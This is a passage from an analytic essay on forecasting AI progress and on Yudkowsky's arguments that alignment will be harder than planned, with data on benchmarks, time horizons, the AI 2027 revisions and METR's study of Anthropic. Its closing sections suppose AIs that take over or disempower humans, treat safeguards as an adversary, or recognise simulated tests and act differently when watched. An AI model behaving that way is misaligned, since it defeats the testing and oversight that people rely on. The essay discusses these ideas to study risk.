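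Hirschman's idea is more useful for judging forecasts of a whole field. Someone who adds a delay for each known obstacle to further AI progress counts the problems that are easy to foresee but leaves out solutions nobody has thought of yet. As Hirschman put it, "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us." The cost floors in the solar models also left out unforeseen solutions.

### When trends fail

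A trend can slow down because its inputs stop growing. Under Wright's law, costs fall steadily over time only while production grows exponentially. Suppose yearly production doubles every two years and then levels off. The next doubling of cumulative production takes about three years, the one after that about six, and the next almost twelve, so the cost falls more and more slowly even though each doubling still cuts it by the same percentage. AI progress has relied on rapid growth in computing power, which would slow if companies' spending on it stopped growing.

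Inputs can also get harder to obtain. Way and colleagues give the example of fossil fuels. Methods of finding and extracting them have improved greatly, but only enough to offset the loss of the easiest deposits, so prices are about where they were 140 years ago.

Trends can speed up too. Farmer and Lafond cite long-term studies of computers in which the rate of improvement itself increased, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. If AIs take over much of AI research, a forecast based on earlier progress could likewise predict advances later than they happen. Farmer and Lafond's 53 records include several sudden changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

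Sometimes the technology keeps improving but the measure stops showing it. If an AI's score on a test rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the second gain looks smaller, although the AI halved its errors both times. At 100%, the test can't measure any further progress. Prices can also understate progress, as with television sets, which got cheaper but also improved greatly in quality.

The trend may also not directly measure the milestone. The price of solar modules does not determine when solar electricity will be cheap, because installation costs have fallen more slowly and storage will matter more as solar power spreads. Forecasts of automated coding have the same problem, since nobody has measured what time horizon an AI needs before a company can do without human programmers. In the earlier example, the time horizon starts at 8 hours and doubles every six months, so a milestone that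 requires 512 hours is three years away. Even if that trend continues exactly, the milestone is eighteen months away if it really requires 64 hours, and four and a half years away if it requires 4,096.

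## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

In the field's early decades, forecasters expected AI progress far too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, which took 40 years instead of 10, a time ratio of 4. Developers of self-driving cars were also too optimistic. In 2017, General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

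Simon was generalising from a few early programs, and General Motors was predicting when it would finish its own project, so neither forecast was based on a trend.

### Outside forecasters have mostly been too slow

Since 2021, forecasters outside AI companies have mostly underestimated AI progress. That year Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, estimated how well AI would do on two tests in June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected a score of about 13% and thought one above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%.

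Most forecasters underestimated AI progress again in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

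| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
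| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. If the panel answered in August 2025, when Todd joined it, the three-hour time horizon took 8 months to arrive instead of the forecast 16, a time ratio (actual over forecast) of 0.5. The revenue target took at most 11 months instead of 16, a ratio of at most about 0.7. Weapons programmes typically have ratios of 1.25 to 1.5.

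Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd misjudged how steady progress looks in test scores. Rising from 10% to 20% can be as easy as rising from 2% to 4%, because both are a doubling, but it looks like a much bigger jump.

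Some forecasts were accurate, and a few overestimated the pace of progress. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions a survey in which respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

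### Mathematics arrived decades early

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in late 2024, the best AI solved about 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest ones for at least several years. A little over a month later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 25%, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*. o3 may have solved only the easier problems, so its score didn't prove Tao wrong. But less than two years later the best score was 94%, which leaves few hard problems unsolved.

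In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, AI reached the milestone in less than two years, when the median forecast was about 29. The ratio of actual to forecast time is 0.06.

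Someone whose median forecast was 2054 might still have given a few per cent to the next two years, so that median did not rule out 2026. Todd, more optimistic than most, gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Long-range forecasts like this one also make forecasters as a group seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. By 2026, events can show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but nobody will know for decades whether another forecast of 2054 was too early. Records of completed projects have the opposite bias, since they leave out the projects that never finish and so hide some of the forecasts that were too optimistic. Forecasts with a near deadline, such as predictions of a test score at the end of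 2025, avoid this distortion because people can soon check them for errors in either direction.

### Company leaders have been slightly too fast

The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, a time ratio of between 1 and 3. This rule of thumb resembles the record of ordinary projects. Leaders are partly forecasting their own companies' plans, and they have investors and recruits to impress. They also see unreleased models and know what their staff are about to try, which may be why they were off by only months.

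In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set unusually clear targets for the company, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman as adding, "We may totally fail at this goal".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) said that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human researchers.

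Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition is easy to satisfy. In the preceding six months, over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with working "under human direction", but someone who expected an intern that could work alone for several days might say OpenAI missed the goal.

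The time ratio is 1.0 by OpenAI's definition. But the company could choose how to interpret the target, so this is better evidence that its agents improved quickly than that its forecasts are accurate.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's dated forecasts show how one group's views changed. When it released *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, according to a later comment from the group.

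In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. At 65% of the predicted pace, events take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario, and at 75% they take about 1.3 times as long.

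The measures behind these averages varied a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from a starting point of 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of the forecasters' original model, but at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

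Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. None of these figures shows that the forecasters were biased, because the scenario followed the year they thought most likely, not their median years.

The group's median forecasts for the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers, moved earlier twice in 2026.

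| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project said that new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, lowering that threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. The new date therefore reflected a judgement about the threshold as well as faster measured progress.

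### How the model produces a skewed date

By August the forecasters had found a method they preferred to time horizons. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give, and d is the doubling time, then

months until an Automated Coder = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

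Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U, 20 for A and five months for d. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives a date of May 2028.

Nobody knows today's uplift very accurately. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, and Kokotajlo thought a METR study's figure of about 1.04 was close to the lowest plausible value.

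| Uplift today | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 1.04 | 44 |

The optimistic value shortens the wait by 8 months, and the pessimistic one lengthens it by 23. Uncertainty about the doubling time widens the range further, because the two errors multiply. The wait is 9 months with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, but more than five years with an uplift of 1.04 and a doubling time of 7 months.

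The full model has two more features that lengthen the right tail. If progress is fast, AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further. If progress is slow, the milestone falls in years when the forecasters expect computing power and research staff to be growing more slowly, which delays it further. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which combine several methods with the forecasters' own judgement, have a long right tail.

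| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's early date is about two and a half years before the median, and the late date is more than 40 years after it. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not count as a forecasting error.

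Three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The forecasters said this made them a little more confident. The agreement was weak reassurance because such methods tend to miss in the same direction, as do different ways of extrapolating the cost of a technology.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published an 11-week study of research at Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

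Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, even though most of the measures they had graded were behind it. In their August models, such a speed-up by November was very unlikely, with less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive.

An overall speed-up of 1.7 implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better software. If AI doubles overall progress by improving software, software must be improving two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor,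 or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

METR's estimate is uncertain. It rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. On that index, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution would be about 1.3-fold, which would have been much less surprising.

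The estimated speedup also depends on where the new trend starts. *Over eight months of progress in two* looks at Anthropic's earlier data, in which one model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far above the trend. Growth is 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a single jump could explain the scores of public models but not those of Anthropic's more recent internal ones.

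Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts a great deal. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (roughly, an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers) to arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's simple extrapolations now range from July 2027 to mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 estimate, the median is February 2027, but it is later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

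Mowshowitz was not surprised. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning of rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November revisions look like late corrections for evidence that people should already have taken into account. But Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some forecasters are now overreacting.

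### Benchmarks and real work

Most of the early scores come from tests with clear right answers. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared time horizons estimated from test scores with data on how agents performed for staff at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the time horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The time horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too high for both companies.

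Naam estimated a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure, so the real horizon at OpenAI was about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's agents have still improved quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's figures for how often the agents succeeded without human help in March and October. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates.

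| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to the rates Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated from METR's tests, but at 80% it hardly grew. The 80% figures are especially uncertain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. But they suggest that the disagreement is mainly about reliability, since agents can do longer tasks than before but still often fail at short ones.

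Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Critics told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal at the 80% success threshold. If nobody could fulfill one request in five, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its measured horizon would be short. METR, by contrast, mostly uses tasks that a human expert has completed. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

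METR never presented its time horizons as a measure of ordinary work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, and that the human times are for someone new to a project. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Naam's estimate is 26.7 hours.

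The tests have also included few tasks of certain lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set took humans between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR has since enlarged the set.

Naam's argument therefore weakens, but doesn't refute, the case that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would become useful. Customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year five months before superforecasters expected $90 billion, and the open mathematics problems that AI solved were not test questions. The argument is stronger against the revised dates for automated research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the measured acceleration may not carry over to messier research.

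### Bias, skew or one shared surprise

Most of the recent forecasting errors were bad surprises for people preparing safeguards, because capabilities arrived earlier than predicted. But these errors are not independent of one another, because the same general improvement in AI raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and brought in customers.

Suppose five forecasts each gave a 10% chance to a result at least as high as the actual one. If the five questions were independent, all five results would be that high once in 100,000 cases. If all five depended on whether the fast trend continued, they could all be that high one time in ten. Todd's forecasts show how easily this happens. Someone who puts every forecast halfway between a fast trend and a slow one will be wrong in the same direction on every question, whichever trend continues.

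Outside forecasters also underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022, on different tests and with different models, which makes it less plausible that their errors came from a single unlucky surprise. The two episodes are some evidence that people who judge how hard a task looks tend to underestimate progress. Modellers who set a minimum for the future cost of solar power made a similar mistake. The episodes are weak evidence of bias in forecasters generally, because company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred over the same period.

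Skew explains less of the record. It explains why events have run behind AI 2027's modal year, but a long right tail gives no reason to expect capabilities to arrive before the median more than half the time. The long tail also didn't help the August forecasts anticipate the November surprise. Lifland's distribution extended to 2070 but still gave little probability to AI already speeding up research so much.

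Forecasters have learned from their misses, so their bias has not been constant. In 2022, after the first episode, Steinhardt made new year-ahead forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the predicted ranges, close to the middle. Todd also corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Moving every date earlier by the same proportion, to make up for the errors of 2021 or early 2025, would have made forecasts like these worse.

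## Whether being wrong about alignment makes it harder

Outside forecasters have mostly been wrong about AI capabilities by expecting them too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that most errors about alignment will also go one way, making it harder than people expect. He has argued that aligning an AI will take longer than people plan and that it will have to work without a full test beforehand. Records of project overruns are evidence about delay, but they can't show whether a method will work the first time that failure would be fatal.

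### How much longer a careful project takes

In 2017 Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and builds a superintelligence without aligning it. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

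| Careless project | Careful project, at least | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 50% |
| 2 years | 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 12 years | 20% |

A careful team that plans for six years and takes six has not overrun, even if a careless rival finished in four. If both projects took 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as planned, as weapons programmes typically do, the careless one would take five to six years and the careful one seven and a half to nine. The gap between them would grow from two years to between two and a half and three.

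Yudkowsky drew his evidence from fields where failure is expensive or engineers get only one attempt. Space probes need extraordinary checking because nobody can repair them after launch. Most of the cost of a rocket goes toward preventing explosions. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, had to keep their code small and approve every part of it. He also thought a nuclear plant that usually doesn't melt down would be harder to build than a coal plant, even without regulation.

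These comparisons make some extra time plausible, but none measures how long careful and careless versions of the same project took. The NASA figure is a cost, and a project can hire more reviewers without taking 100 times as long. The 50% is therefore a guess, and it could be too high if the careless project needs some of the same work anyway. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it more useful as well as better behaved, so a company in a hurry would probably still do it.

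The guess is also based on the extra work a careful team has to do. The team must build monitoring tools, and perhaps a separate AI to inspect the main one. It waits for people to approve major actions, and stops to find the cause of strange behaviour instead of patching it. It must also make every part stronger than necessary, because it doesn't know which one will nearly fail.

One of Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote a longer list in July 2017, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. The author imagines a company that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored the consequences, and asks what might force the company to stop and redesign. The team might want an alarm for forbidden kinds of thought but be unable to read the system's thoughts. It might block reasoning about geopolitics and find that the whole system stops working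 because some unrelated part depended on that reasoning. Many of the repairs would take months. The author compares an AI's internals to the code of a space probe, where the worst failures seem to come from a reliable module that produces a wrong but valid-looking result.

The list has 17 possible problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an independent 10% chance of happening and would cause a four-month delay. No single problem is likely, but there is an 83% chance of at least one, and the average total delay is 6.8 months.

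Yudkowsky thinks a team should add such a delay to its estimate before anyone knows which problem will cause it. He is right if the estimate is a mean. He also said that tomorrow's surprises shouldn't be much more likely to be unpleasant than pleasant. Calibration doesn't require this, because good surprises can be rarer but larger.

A list of problems also leaves out developments that could save time. In 2017, redesigning a system took human programmers months, and AI agents can now do some of that work. A team that counts only the problems will overestimate how long its work will take.

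Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence was that AI researchers had underestimated hard problems before, once assigning computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. Since 2021, though, outside forecasters have mostly overestimated how hard AI progress would be. Yudkowsky's answer was that a sufficiently general AI might learn to see without much extra work, but it wouldn't have good goals just because it was generally intelligent. If so, neither the early failures nor the recent successes are good evidence of how hard alignment will be.

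### The rocket that flies higher on less fuel

In a podcast interview in early 2023, Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that the optimists would be right only if the error made alignment easier. He said that people building their first rocket will probably make a mistake, but that it would be surprising if the mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel.

This is a good argument about a design that someone has already tuned. Suppose a rocket's performance is 100 − d², where d is the distance between one setting and its best value. If the designers believe d is zero but are off by 3 in either direction, performance is 91, and no error in the setting can raise it above 100. But they might also be wrong about the 100. The best possible rocket might score 80 or 120, and the argument is no reason to think 80 is more likely.

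Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, replied that machine learning doesn't behave like rocketry. Swapping a fuel tank with a fin would destroy the rocket, but researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with little loss of performance. They can also join parts of separately trained networks, and add or remove skills by doing arithmetic on the networks' internal numbers. Doubling a network's size alone usually works, while doubling a rocket's fuel tanks at random would make it explode. Larger models also tend to learn faster and become more robust.

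Most of these results show that changes do little damage, which is weaker than showing that mistakes help. Scaling is a better example of a good surprise. But all of these examples concern how well networks perform, and an AI that performs well in tests may still have goals its developers didn't intend.

Pope also described a case where Yudkowsky overestimated how hard a technique was. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, an early way to generate images, were too finicky to have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, had them working within a day. Matthew Gray, who commented at length on Pope's reply, agreed that this counted against Yudkowsky. But Gray had heard that many people had tried similar ideas and failed. If so, Goodfellow's success is unrepresentative because it leaves out the failures, just as an average overrun is unrepresentative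 if it leaves out cancelled projects.

Pope and Gray disagreed more about computer security, another field Yudkowsky uses as a guide. A defence that stops 99% of attacks today may soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argued that training has no such attacker, and that a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution. Gray replied that safety researchers should always ask what happens if the AI thinks about their safeguards. Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an opponent, but thought the aim should be to avoid creating one. Security is therefore a poor model for training an AI, but a better one for testing whether the training worked.

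### Whose estimate is wrong

Pope also objected that the effect of a mistake depends on who makes it. If an engineer expects a rocket to fly for several reasons and one of them is wrong, the rocket is less likely to fly. But Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic who expects the rocket to fail, and a critic's mistakes should make people more hopeful. For example, suppose a critic starts at even odds and has three independent arguments, each of which doubles the odds of failure. The odds are then 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of failure. If one argument is worthless, they fall to 4 to 1, or 80%.

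Pope acknowledged that Yudkowsky's words were ambiguous. He did not dispute the logic if Yudkowsky meant mistakes made by optimists. Gray took Yudkowsky to mean that designs usually perform worse than their engineers expect, which would not be true if engineers were calibrated or pessimistic.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the analogy was a bad way to judge difficulty. He argued that people assessing a rocket in advance list the problems and then look for solutions. They can easily notice the heat of re-entry but fail to think of a new ceramic tile that would withstand it, which makes them too pessimistic. Gray answered that engineers rarely solve a technical problem by accident. For example, Thomas Edison didn't pick a tungsten filament for the light bulb by luck, and the change to tungsten took decades.

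Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky had been discussing how likely people were to solve the whole problem. This is a strong answer because researchers who spend years on the problem may find a solution they didn't know they needed, which a first design rarely contains. This is Hirschman's point about unforeseen creativity.

Gray conceded that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky's own estimate from other people's. Gray noted that it isn't unusual for outside observers to overestimate difficulty. If a company says that an alignment project will take four years, a critic says twelve, and it takes seven, the result is a bad surprise for the company and a good one for the critic. Whether surprises about the project were mostly bad therefore depends on whose forecast is used.

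The evidence on overruns fits this example. Weapons planners and students were too optimistic about their own work, but people judging other students' work or the future cost of solar power were too pessimistic. This evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's warning to AI companies much better than it supports his own forecast.

Very pessimistic forecasters also can't become much more pessimistic. If someone gives alignment a 2% chance of success, bad news can lower that estimate by at most 2 percentage points, while good news could raise it by up to 98.

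### When nobody can try again

Yudkowsky's more recent writing puts more weight on mistakes that nobody can undo. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would kill everyone. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* links this idea to the first time, if there is one, that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

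Yudkowsky uses historical examples to argue that earlier experience and clever repair plans do not remove the danger. Engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they permanently lost contact. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked during the eleven-month flight and then exploded, a fault that tests on Earth had not reproduced. France built the Maginot Line using lessons from the First World War, but fell in 1940 after German troops came through the Ardennes forest faster than its generals had thought possible.

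Since Yudkowsky chose these cases because they failed, they can't show how often such projects fail. Viking 1 is an especially awkward example because it worked for six years before it failed, and its planned mission was only about 90 days. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that both sides in a war get only one attempt, and Germany's invasion of France succeeded.

Some of the failures weren't complete surprises either. French war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded them. The essay also discusses the Chernobyl reactor, and another commenter wrote that at least two people had described in classified reports how it could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities had judged the technical fix too expensive. Allowing more time for unknown problems would not have helped in these cases, because the people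 in charge were warned and didn't act.

Having only one attempt makes the consequences of an error worse, but it doesn't make success unlikely. In the earlier example of rework, each round of building and testing had a 60% chance of passing. A team that can try again finishes two months late on average, while a team with the same skill and the same number of mistakes but only one attempt has a 40% chance of failing permanently.

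Teams can reduce the risk of failure by spending more on preparation. After SpaceX's Starship failed on its first test flight in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that someone whose most powerful rocket fails on its first outing isn't qualified to run a company building artificial general intelligence. A critic replied that SpaceX hadn't tried hard to avoid failure, because it could learn from one. The important question is how much more it would have cost to succeed the first time, with experiments but without launching any similarly large rocket. The critic thought an extra 10% would be manageable, while a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem. Another commenter expected costs to rise much more steeply, since cutting the risk of failure from 10% to 1% might take ten times the budget.

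The critic also objected that people confuse having no second attempt with having no chance to experiment. Yudkowsky now agrees that the two are different. He accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs, but denies that this makes the first dangerous AI a mere repetition of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained in the comments that critics keep arguing against the claim that experiments teach nothing. Another commenter said the real disagreement is over whether people will learn enough.

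Sam Marks, who had criticised Yudkowsky's earlier writing on this point, accepts that there will be critical attempts. But Marks expects work on weaker AIs to reduce the danger substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. The essay didn't change Marks's mind, because it shows that preparation can fail but doesn't estimate how much preparation helps.

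Some invented figures show how much depends on that estimate. Suppose an untested alignment method has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw, and researchers fix every flaw they find while testing weaker AIs. One commenter expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. The last column is therefore calculated for five independent attempts, with no learning between them.

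| Share of fatal flaws found in advance | Chance of failure, one attempt | Chance of at least one failure, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 36% | 89% |

### How much will carry over from weaker AIs

The case for optimism is that each new model differs only a little from the last. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous writer lc reviews Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism and argues that researchers only need to handle the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the next step, so the methods used on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Yudkowsky expected many problems to appear after a sudden jump in capabilities, and lc saw no such jump. But lc wrote this before METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which leaves less time for each step even if the steps stay small.

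A commenter replied to lc that steady progress in capabilities can produce a sudden change in danger. Suppose a model's score rises by one point a month, and the model can fool its tests only once the score passes zero. The developers would see no difference as the score rose from −50 to −1, but two months later it would reach 1 and the tests would be unreliable. Yudkowsky makes a related point about France, whose army had no time to rebuild its defences even though German units crossed the border one after another.

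AI also differs from rockets in a way that favours the pessimists. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that an AI, unlike a rocket, might work out that it is being tested. Engineers can learn how a spacecraft will fly with an astronaut by flying it with a dummy of the same weight. But if an AI recognises that a chance to take over a company is simulated, the test may teach developers little about what it would do with a real one. The same commenter adds that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking AI companies' reasoning.

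Even if Pope's objection to the rocket analogy is correct and neural networks tolerate crude changes far better than rockets do, they may still be harder to test in advance.

The steps of Yudkowsky's case rest on very different kinds of support.

| Step | Main support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teams will finish later than they plan | Overrun data | Strong when a team sets its own date |
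| Careful projects take at least 50% longer than careless ones | Analogy | Some extra time is likely, but the 50% is a guess |
| Mistakes make a design work worse | Analogy with rockets | Good for finely tuned designs, weaker for neural networks |
| Alignment is harder than people think | Overrun data for builders, a prior view for critics | Depends on whose estimate is the baseline |
| A critical failure would be permanent | A prior view of what advanced AIs could do | Most people in the dispute accept it for superintelligence |
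| Tests on weaker AIs will miss too much | A prior view of how hard alignment is | Unsettled, and the most important for the outcome |

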